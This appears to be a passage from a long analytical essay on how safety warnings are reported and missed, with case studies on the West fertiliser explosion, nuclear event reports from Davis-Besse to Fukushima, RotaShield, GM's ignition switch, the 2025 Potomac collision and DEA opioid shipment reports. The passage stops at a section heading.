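A fire chief with a Tier II form does not need to predict an explosion to teach the crew to stay away from a fertiliser warehouse once a fire has taken hold. The lesson takes so little time that it is worth giving at all 104 sites, even if none of them ever explodes. The form already contained what the chief needed to know about the site, but a duty to plan and the knowledge that the chemical could explode were missing.

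### Who or what started the fire

Investigators still disagree about the cause of the fire. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports that the board left open faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson. In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. It named no suspect and offered a reward for information. Critics objected that it had reached this conclusion largely by eliminating accidental causes rather than from direct evidence of arson.

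If the bureau is right, better wiring would not have prevented the fire. However the fire started, the firefighters faced the same fertiliser in the same wooden building, so the cause does not affect whether they should have known about the fertiliser.

### Beirut

In Beirut, senior officials knew about the danger. About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate had been in a warehouse at the port since 2014, when the authorities unloaded it from an abandoned ship. Over the next few years customs officials wrote repeatedly to a judge for permission to export or sell it. In July 2020 Lebanon's state security agency warned the president and the prime minister by letter. Two weeks later, on 4 August, the stockpile exploded and killed more than 200 people.

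An inventory law like EPCRA would have added little, because officials already knew the quantity and location of the stockpile and had been warned about it. Two weeks may have been too short to move all of it, but officials had six years to act after the first letters. Agencies can also be slow to use data they already hold, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration was with opioid shipments.

### US chemical reporting since the explosion

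In July 2015, OSHA tried to narrow its retail exemption. The change would have brought more than 3,800 fertiliser dealers under the process safety standard because of the ammonia they stocked. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 because OSHA had not followed the required rule-making procedure. EPCRA's exemption is part of the statute, so only Congress can remove it. The fertiliser industry's main trade association said in 2013 that it should be removed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016), a web page archived in January 2017, lists all 19 of the board's recommendations as still open a year after its report.

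The EPA tightened its risk management rule in 2017, loosened it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024, each time without adding ammonium nitrate. In 2025, under the second Trump administration, the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule and took down an online tool that let people look up the plans of nearby sites. In 2026 it proposed to undo much of that rule.

CFATS lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to require reports and inspect sites. The department had been the only one of the three main federal agencies to collect reports of ammonium nitrate stocks. After the lapse, the main report of those stocks under federal law was the Tier II form, which federal agencies do not routinely receive.

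The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have closed the Chemical Safety Board. Congress had refused several times to close it during the first Trump administration.

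## Nuclear event reports before accidents

In the United States, chemical inventories mostly go to offices that cannot make a plant change anything. Nuclear event reports go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every commercial reactor, employs engineers to read the reports and can order a reactor to shut down. A report that reaches the NRC has therefore passed the fourth step of the warning chain. The fifth step, picking that report out from the others, is harder because nearly all of them describe failures that did not lead to accidents. A 1977 report described most of what would go wrong at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

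### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, both had reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. In these reactors, water cools the core under such high pressure that it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. Operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. That works badly if the relief valve sticks open:

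1. Steam escapes through the valve and the pressure falls.
2. At the lower pressure, some of the water around the core boils, and the bubbles take up more room than the water did.
3. The bubbles push water into the pressurizer, so its level rises while the reactor is losing water.
4. The operators see a high level, conclude that the reactor has too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling pumps.

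On 24 September 1977, a false signal closed a feedwater valve at Davis-Besse, and the relief valve then opened nine times and stuck open, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The core was undamaged.

Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power when its relief valve stuck on 28 March 1979. The operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason, but they took more than two hours to close the backup valve. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

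### Where the lesson stopped

The first four steps of the chain worked. The plant reported the event, and both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox investigated it. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that neither had told other plants what the operators should have done.

Staff at Babcock & Wilcox had tried to get operators clearer instructions before the accident. Joseph Kelly, an engineer whom the company had sent to Davis-Besse, proposed such instructions in November 1977. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core, and asked the company to tell its customers to keep the pumps running. Another manager worried that Dunn's instructions might overfill the system and in August asked a third group to settle the question, which was still unresolved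 when the accident happened. The President's Commission concluded that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the accident. It also counted nine earlier occasions when relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company had not told its customers about them.

The NRC also made poor use of the information it had. In January 1978 its staff circulated an internal note about misleading pressurizer levels but did not send it to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, raised concerns about Davis-Besse with his superiors for months, then took them to two of the five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

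Dunn's memo was on record, specific and written more than a year before the accident. It is less clear whether the 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse stood out from other events. The NRC later scored past events by how close they had come to damaging a core, and its list has eleven serious ones between September 1977 and the accident. Davis-Besse's ties for the lowest score. Eight others scored higher, including one at Three Mile Island itself.

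The score measures how close one plant came to damage on one day, not how likely other crews are to make the same mistake. Every crew with the same training was likely to make this one. A letter telling operators not to trust the pressurizer level would have cost little, and it would have been worth sending even if only one such event in a thousand ended badly.

### The rules that followed

American plants filed event reports before 1979 under the terms of their individual licences. In 1983 the NRC issued uniform requirements in two sections of the federal regulations. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant must telephone the agency within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must send a written licensee event report, now within 60 days. The report covers the causes, the safety consequences, the repairs and any similar past events at the plant.

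That last requirement would not have made Three Mile Island's owner mention Davis-Besse, which was a different plant. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded in December 1979 to share lessons, are responsible for spotting patterns across plants. Plants also usually don't have to report the failure of one of several parallel sets of safety equipment, even though a second set may be out of service in the same week. NRC analysts partly make up for this gap by reading inspection reports.

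The agency's other response was the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which looks for event reports that describe part of a sequence of events that could lead to core damage. A committee reviewing the NRC's risk estimates had recommended analysing such precursors as they appeared in 1978, but the agency set up the programme only after the Three Mile Island accident.

### How the NRC scores an event

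A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, first checks each report against a list of criteria, such as an emergency shutdown with complications or the loss of a safety system. This screening removes about 85% of reports. For the rest, analysts estimate the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already failed.

Suppose an invented plant has lost its outside power supply. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 5% of the time. If both fail, other equipment and quick repairs still save the core 98% of the time. When everything is in working order, the chance that a power cut damages the core is

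0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

Now suppose that one generator was already broken when the power failed. The other starts, and nothing bad happens. To score the event, analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and leave everything else to chance:

1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The NRC calls this score the conditional core damage probability. The invented plant lost most of its protection that evening, although no harm resulted, and the score measures how much it lost.

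A broken generator also gets a score even if the power never fails. Suppose the generator was broken for three months and the chance of a power cut in that time was 0.75%. The chance of core damage was 0.0075 × 0.001, compared with 0.0075 × 0.00005 if the generator had worked. The increase is about seven in a million. Both calculations assume that the generators fail independently. If they shared a fault, such as bad fuel, the true risk would be higher.

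| Score | Name |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

Some plants have a higher threshold for events that shut down the reactor, so that routine shutdowns don't count as precursors. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and burned for 41 minutes, and the reactor shut down automatically. The event scored six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so it was not a precursor. That October, one of the plant's diesel generators failed during a 24-hour test. The NRC put the period at risk at 94 days and provisionally counted the failure as a precursor. Waterford had filed no event report about the generator, and the NRC learned of the failure's importance through an inspection.

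### The yearly count

Plants issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, or about one in 18 of all the reports. The Waterford generator was a tenth precursor.

There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC found no rising trend, although diesel generator failures caused 16 precursors in three years, tying the record.

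These scores come too late to warn anyone about the event itself. The 2024 results appeared in April 2025, and the 2025 results in June 2026. The scores are meant to show which kinds of failure recur, and the plants receive the individual analyses to learn from.

The scores are hard to check because core damage is so rare at American reactors. The NRC's list has 49 significant precursors from 1973 to 2002, and their scores add up to about 1.0, so on average one of those events should have damaged a core. None did, though the list leaves out the accident at Three Mile Island, which did. With numbers this small, that is about as close a match as one could expect. But two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and a cooling failure at Rancho Seco in 1978, account for 70% of the total, so its accuracy depends mostly on those two scores.

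*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Domestic safety regulation was only one of the four areas they covered, alongside subjects such as arms races and treaties.

Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 49 significant precursors, including the last.

### The hole in the reactor lid

In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A tube that cracked all the way round could shoot out and leave a hole in the lid. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to plants with similar reactors. It asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

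Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to delay the inspection until the end of March 2002. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The inspection found cracked tubes. In March, workers repairing one of them found that boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold back the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island, and the NRC scored it at six in 1,000.

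This was arguably a success for reporting. A fault at one plant led the regulator to make others look for the same fault, which had not happened after 1977. The search found the damage before the lining broke, and several weeks earlier than it would otherwise have been found.

One reason to call it a near failure is that nobody was looking for corrosion, as the bulletin was about cracks. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream's *davis besse documentary* (2002) that by 1998 the boric acid on the vessel was so thick that workers could not see the metal underneath. He said that the acid alone should have raised an alarm and that FirstEnergy had not reported it. An NRC official described staff using crowbars to break off the deposits. GAO reproduced a picture, shown to the NRC's resident inspector in 2000, of rust and boric acid on the lid.

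The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, criticised the delay in a report of 30 December 2002. He found that the agency had let the plant run past the deadline largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant, when the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The official who had sent the draft order to the commissioners told Bell that he had never intended to issue the order.

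The five commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. Their reply, in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), called four of Bell's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. The commissioners pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed plants to justify a later date, that the technical staff had agreed unanimously that waiting was safe, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. They described blaming the staff for corrosion they did not know about as "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

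The commissioners had a point about hindsight, but their reply was more reassuring than the staff's analysis. According to an NRC report quoted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the risk of waiting could exceed the agency's normal guidelines, but the public would not face undue risk.

Both sides of that dispute overlook the weakest step, which was the information the NRC staff relied on. They based their decision partly on FirstEnergy's false answers about its earlier inspections of the lid. The hole had been growing for years before the 47-day delay. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two of those employees. As with Boeing and the FAA, the regulator was judging a risk from an account that left out the worst part. If FirstEnergy had answered truthfully, the NRC would probably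 have had the proof it seemed to be waiting for.

### TEPCO's inspection records

Japan's largest utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), falsified its reports for much longer. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for the contractor General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks in a steam dryer at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The regulator gave his name to TEPCO and left the company to investigate itself.

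The case took two years to become public. In August 2002 the regulator and TEPCO disclosed 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records at three plants, dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for checks. In 2007, after the government had ordered utilities to search their records, TEPCO also admitted that it had concealed an unplanned chain reaction that lasted about seven hours at a Fukushima Daiichi reactor in 1978.

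The rules gave TEPCO a reason to hide small cracks. Japan had no standard for how much wear was safe in an old reactor, so engineers had to judge used parts as if they were new, and a harmless crack could mean a long and expensive shutdown. Japan introduced such a standard in 2003, which might have made honest reports about cracks more likely but did not address hazards outside the reactor, such as the sea.

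### The 15.7-metre estimate

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid. Within an hour a tsunami flooded the site and most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The ground around those reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO's official estimate of the highest possible tsunami was 6.1 metres.

TEPCO also had a much higher estimate. In 2002 a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO used that conclusion in a trial calculation, which gave a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the site. Its nuclear managers discussed the result that summer, decided not to start building defences, and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method.

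The government's investigation committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, found that in September 2009 TEPCO told the regulator about a different calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, that gave more than 8 metres. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. It had known the figure for almost three years, and the regulator had no time to act on it.

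Earlier disclosure might not have changed much. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this and gave it no specific instructions. The commission called the accident man-made and argued that the industry had captured its regulators. If the commission was right, the warning chain would have broken at the sixth step even if TEPCO had reported the estimate in 2008.

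The estimate itself was also open to doubt, because it assumed that an earthquake like one from 1896, much further north, could happen off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. Japanese courts have mostly accepted that TEPCO's managers could reasonably have wanted more study, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of professional negligence. The same court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built for the estimated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

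A lesser warning helped protect Tokai No. 2, another plant on the same coast. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture, where the plant stands, published its own tsunami estimates, and the owner decided to raise the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there, higher than the old wall. Workers had almost finished sealing the raised wall when the water arrived, and one of the three pumps that cooled the backup generators flooded. The other two kept working, and the reactor cooled down safely.

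## Vaccine injuries, car defects and near-collisions: finding a pattern in many reports

The NRC can score a single event because engineers know how a broken generator could lead to a damaged core. Most reports about vaccines or cars can't be scored this way. If a baby's bowel becomes blocked five days after a vaccination, examining that baby won't settle whether the vaccine caused it, because some babies get the same blockage without any vaccine. An analyst has to count such cases and compare the count with the number expected without the vaccine.

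### RotaShield

On 31 August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison group. Chance could explain the difference, and the trials were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible. The extra risk turned out to be about 1 in 10,000, or only about one extra case in trials of that size.

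Officials prepared for the risk anyway. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises on American vaccination policy asked for monitoring. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) gained a search term for it, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

The FDA runs VAERS with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers must pass on every adverse event reported to them, while doctors and parents may report what they suspect. Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination, compared with four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. RotaShield's package insert had asked doctors to report such cases, which may explain part of the increase.

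By 7 July there were 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a notice published that month, estimated how many cases chance alone would produce. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. One week after each dose adds up to about 28,800 years of infant life.
2. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception for every 100,000 years of infant life.
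3. So about 15 infants would have fallen ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless (28,800 × 51 / 100,000).

VAERS had 11 such cases, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. But doctors don't report everything, and CDC later estimated that VAERS had received about half the cases, which would put the actual number at about 22. The expected number was also uncertain. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the background rate for American infants at between 18 and 56 per 100,000, which would make the expected number anywhere from 5 to 16.

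The timing was more persuasive. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between three and seven days after a dose. People are more likely to report an illness that closely follows an injection, so some clustering would appear even with a harmless vaccine. But if that were the only cause, a few of the illnesses should have begun in the first two days, and none did.

According to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), CDC began its investigation on 27 May, after nine reports. It used hospital records, which include the unvaccinated babies that VAERS leaves out. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care company in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. The higher figure was based on one sick baby, and the margin of error for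 the comparison ran from a slightly lower risk to a fifty-fold increase. In Minnesota the rate was 292, nearly six times New York's, and was based on three babies.

On 16 July 1999 CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. It conceded that none of its three sources was conclusive but was worried that they all agreed. It also noted that a pause would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

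The full studies then confirmed the danger. A case-control study compares people who have an illness with similar people who don't, and checks how many in each group had the suspected exposure. The CDC's case-control study covered 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without, in 19 states. In the three to seven days after their first dose, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop the blockage as infants who had not had the vaccine. In a separate study of 463,277 children in health insurance plans, the risk was 30 times as high. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October, and the advisory committee dropped its recommendation two weeks later.

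CDC suspended the rotavirus vaccine seven months after the first VAERS report and seven weeks after it began investigating. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, compares the decision to the removal of the Broad Street pump handle, which followed John Snow's research on cholera in Victorian London. CDC was judging its own work, but the dates support the comparison.

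### Was withdrawal right?

RotaShield did cause intussusception. The argument is over whether a risk of about 1 in 10,000 justified giving up the vaccine.

*A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2011) cites an estimate that rotavirus hospitalized 55,000 American children each year and killed 20 to 40. In trials, the vaccine had prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million infants born each year would have caused about 400 extra bowel blockages and prevented roughly 40,000 hospital stays.

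Supporters of withdrawal could reply that the two harms differ. Eight of the first 15 infants needed surgery, while American hospitals can treat nearly all rotavirus diarrhoea with fluids. Parents who see a vaccine injure healthy babies may also refuse other vaccines.

That reply is much weaker in poor countries. Rotavirus killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. At the American rate, giving RotaShield to all of the roughly 130 million infants born each year would have caused about 13,000 extra blockages. Even if all 13,000 affected infants had died, the vaccine would have saved lives overall as long as it prevented more than about 2% of rotavirus deaths. This assumes that the American risk applied elsewhere, which nobody had established. Once Wyeth withdrew the vaccine, other countries could no longer decide for themselves whether to use it.

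After RotaShield, American infants had no rotavirus vaccine until 2006. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that the two vaccines that replaced it cause about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in several countries. Regulators have kept both in use, though RotaShield's rate of 10 per 100,000 was not far above that range.

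Schwartz (2012), in *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk*, notes that people regularly cite RotaShield as proof that vaccine monitoring works. The monitoring did work in that it gave officials a good estimate of the risk within months. But they still had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and more reports would not have settled that question.

### Carmakers' early warning reports

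In 2000 Americans learned that Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers were coming apart at high speed, in crashes that killed more than 200 people. Ford had already replaced the tyres in several other countries. Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which requires carmakers to send early warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that can order recalls.

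Every quarter, larger carmakers list each claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also count complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports, in which company staff or dealers assess a fault. They sort the counts by model, model year and component.

General Motors (GM) was filing these reports while it sold the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other cars with a faulty ignition switch. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the air bags from opening in a crash.

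One driver with this fault might complain of stalling, another of heavy steering and a third of an air bag that stayed shut. These complaints would be filed under different components, so one defect could look like three small problems. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, criticised the coding rules, which sorted a car's thousands of parts into 24 broad categories and left manufacturers much freedom in choosing among them. NHTSA did little to check their choices.

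The audit also criticised NHTSA for running some of its statistical tests without a base case, meaning an estimate of what the results would look like if no defect existed. The agency's staff therefore could not tell a real trend from random variation. CDC had calculated such an estimate, though a rough one, for RotaShield.

### What NHTSA saw in 2007

In 2007 the head of the NHTSA division that screens for defects recommended a formal investigation into air bags that had failed to open in Cobalts and Ions. A panel of agency officials turned it down that November. NHTSA's acting head, David Friedman, told Congress in 2014 that the cars had not stood out from similar models.

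NHTSA did have something to compare the Cobalt with, but the comparison was a poor one. Air bags are supposed to stay shut in many crashes, so complaints about them include a lot of cases with no defect, which would have diluted the complaints caused by the switch. A count of crashes in which the air bags stayed shut *and* the key was out of the "run" position would have been much more useful.

A state trooper had already made that connection while investigating an October 2006 Cobalt crash in Wisconsin that killed two teenagers. He wrote that the ignition switch seemed to have moved out of "run" before the crash and that the air bags had not opened. NHTSA had his report in 2007, but according to the inspector general, two of its staff reviewed it and did not note the connection.

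The trooper's report was on record, specific and seven years early. It could also be told apart from the other reports, at least by a reader who knew that the agency was puzzling over the air bags in the same cars.

GM knew more about the defect than NHTSA did. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who had examined Lehman's collapse, investigated the switch for GM's board. He found that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, and that GM had improved the part in 2006 without changing its number, which later confused the company's own investigators. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. The DOT Office of Inspector General linked the defect to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries. In 2015 GM admitted hiding the defect from NHTSA and paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. The year before, Toyota had forfeited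 $1.2 billion for concealing defects in its own cars.

NHTSA's choice of cases made weak signals harder to follow up. The DOT Office of Inspector General testified to the Senate that the defects office favoured problems likely to end in recalls, so its staff did a lot of investigating before opening a formal investigation. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but an unexplained pattern rarely seems likely to end in a recall.

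The inspector general made 17 recommendations. In December 2015 Congress raised the maximum fine for a carmaker from $35 million to $105 million and made some extra funding for NHTSA depend on carrying out the recommendations. There was reason to doubt that the agency would follow through, because audits in 2002, 2004 and 2011 had already criticized the same NHTSA office. After the 2011 audit, NHTSA wrote a training plan for its investigators, but DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that it had not carried out the plan. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required individual crash reports for automated cars, which a later section covers.

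### Close calls over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path over the Potomac River, and the jet was coming in to land on runway 33. According to NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach. The Army helicopter was flying above 200 feet.

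Several organisations had records of earlier encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | Who could see it | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and a data-sharing programme it runs with airlines | 2013–2024 | 90 close calls with helicopters among 172,518 reports |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and the same programme | 2020–2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
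| ASRS, the NASA database | Anyone | 1988–2024 | 33 close calls |
| Radar tracks | FAA and the same programme | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| The Army's near-miss reports | Army | 2019–2025 | None near the airport |

The 15,214 cases, about one for every 62 commercial flights at the airport, were not all near-collisions. Controllers there routinely let a helicopter pilot who could see a plane take responsibility for avoiding it, and radar doesn't show when they had done so. In the 85 most alarming cases, about one every two weeks, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically of each other.

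Nobody had an expected number to compare with either figure. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close" and had not used its radar data to track such encounters before the accident.

The one possible comparison with other airports would have been reassuring, but it left out the most dangerous place, where planes landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4. Airliners carry a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Near this airport, it gave 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system gives none to a descending plane below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground. Planes landing on runway 33 were well below that height when they crossed Route 4.

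### Why the route stayed

Controllers at the airport had identified the place anyway. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided there in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Former members told the NTSB that they raised the idea again in later years and never received a formal answer. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. Investigators could not find documents for any of these requests, so this account relies on the former members' memories.

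A later proposal has better support. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" around Washington on the helicopter chart, one of them where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The manager of the FAA's charting office testified that her office received a request for chart changes in 2023. It made the other changes but left out the hotspots because the term applied to places on the ground. This warning passes all four tests. The controllers named three places, and the collision happened at one of them more than a year later.

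The FAA's automated screening software flagged 874 encounters around the airport as risky between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near-collision, largely because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA's rules also required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

Other organisations had some of the relevant information. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety and did not participate in the data-sharing programme. Many helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and when one found out, it changed its procedures. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the radar data. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

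After the crash, the analysis took six weeks. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called the separation between Route 4 and runway 33 an "intolerable risk", and three days later the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. In its final report, adopted in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review it or act on recommendations, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. One of the report's 50 recommendations is that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters, but the NTSB cannot require the FAA to do so.

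### What differed

| | RotaShield | GM ignition switch | Washington collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who analysed the reports | CDC, with the FDA | NHTSA | The FAA and others, separately |
| Expected rate | About 15 cases in the week after a dose | Air bag complaints about similar cars | None |
| Confirming study | Began after nine reports | Officials declined one in 2007 | After the crash |
| Action | Suspension, July 1999 | Recall, February 2014 | Route removed, March 2025 |
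| Time since the early sign | 7 months after the first report | About 6 years after the panel's decision | Nearly 12 years after the 2013 near-collision |

Legal power does not explain the difference. NHTSA could order a recall and the FAA could redraw its own chart, whereas CDC could only make a recommendation and rely on doctors to follow it. But CDC was clearly responsible for the question. Doctors looked to it for advice on whether to give the vaccine, and it had been watching for this side effect since before the first report.

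Acting would not have been too expensive either. NHTSA only had to open an investigation in 2007, and the FAA could have marked a hotspot on a chart at almost no cost. Both agencies seem to have wanted strong evidence before taking even a small step. NHTSA looked for cases likely to end in a recall, and the FAA's reviewers looked for broken rules. CDC, by contrast, began a study when its count was still no higher than chance would produce, and the study gave it the evidence it lacked.

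The problem with RotaShield was also easier to detect. The blockage was rare and distinctive, came within days of a dose, and affected about one infant in 10,000. CDC contrasts this with the oral polio vaccine, which paralysed about one person for every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, and with illnesses that develop too slowly to cluster in the first week after a dose.

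## Opioid shipment reports and the DEA's slow response

The FAA had no expected number to compare its close calls with, and NHTSA had a poor one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices legal drugs that people may abuse, could have calculated a good one from its own files, because American companies must report their sales of strong painkillers to it. In the 2000s, some small-town pharmacies were receiving dozens of times as many pills as an ordinary pharmacy. The DEA could immediately suspend a pharmacy's right to buy these drugs, but it took years to act in some of the worst cases and never acted in at least one.

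The pills were mostly oxycodone and hydrocodone, opioids in the same family as morphine and heroin. Opioid overdoses killed nearly 3 in every 100,000 Americans in 2000 and 15 in 2017, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). By 2017 most of the deaths involved heroin or illegally made fentanyl, but nearly 80% of people who began abusing illegal opioids in the 2000s had started with prescription opioids.

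### The two reports

Anyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses these drugs must register with the DEA. Wholesale distributors buy pills from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Three of them (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) control about 85% of the American drug supply. Distributors must send the DEA two kinds of reports.

The DEA collects shipment reports in a database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. Each record lists the seller, buyer, drug, quantity and date of one transaction. About 1,100 manufacturers and distributors report roughly 90 million transactions a year, some filing monthly and some quarterly. An analyst can add up everything one pharmacy bought from all its suppliers, follow the total over time and compare it with other pharmacies' totals. Individual distributors can't do this because each sees only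 its own sales.

ARCOS tracks pills only as far as the pharmacy. State databases record which doctor prescribed them and which patient received them, and some states have let the DEA search theirs only with a subpoena or a warrant. ARCOS also leaves out some weaker opioids, such as tramadol.

The second duty is to tell the local DEA office about suspicious orders when the distributor discovers them, and not to fill them. The regulations define these as orders of unusual size, unusual frequency or a pattern that departs substantially from the normal one. Filing an ARCOS record only requires a distributor to copy out a sale, but reporting a suspicious order requires it to judge its own customer and turn down the business.

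### How unusual Kermit was

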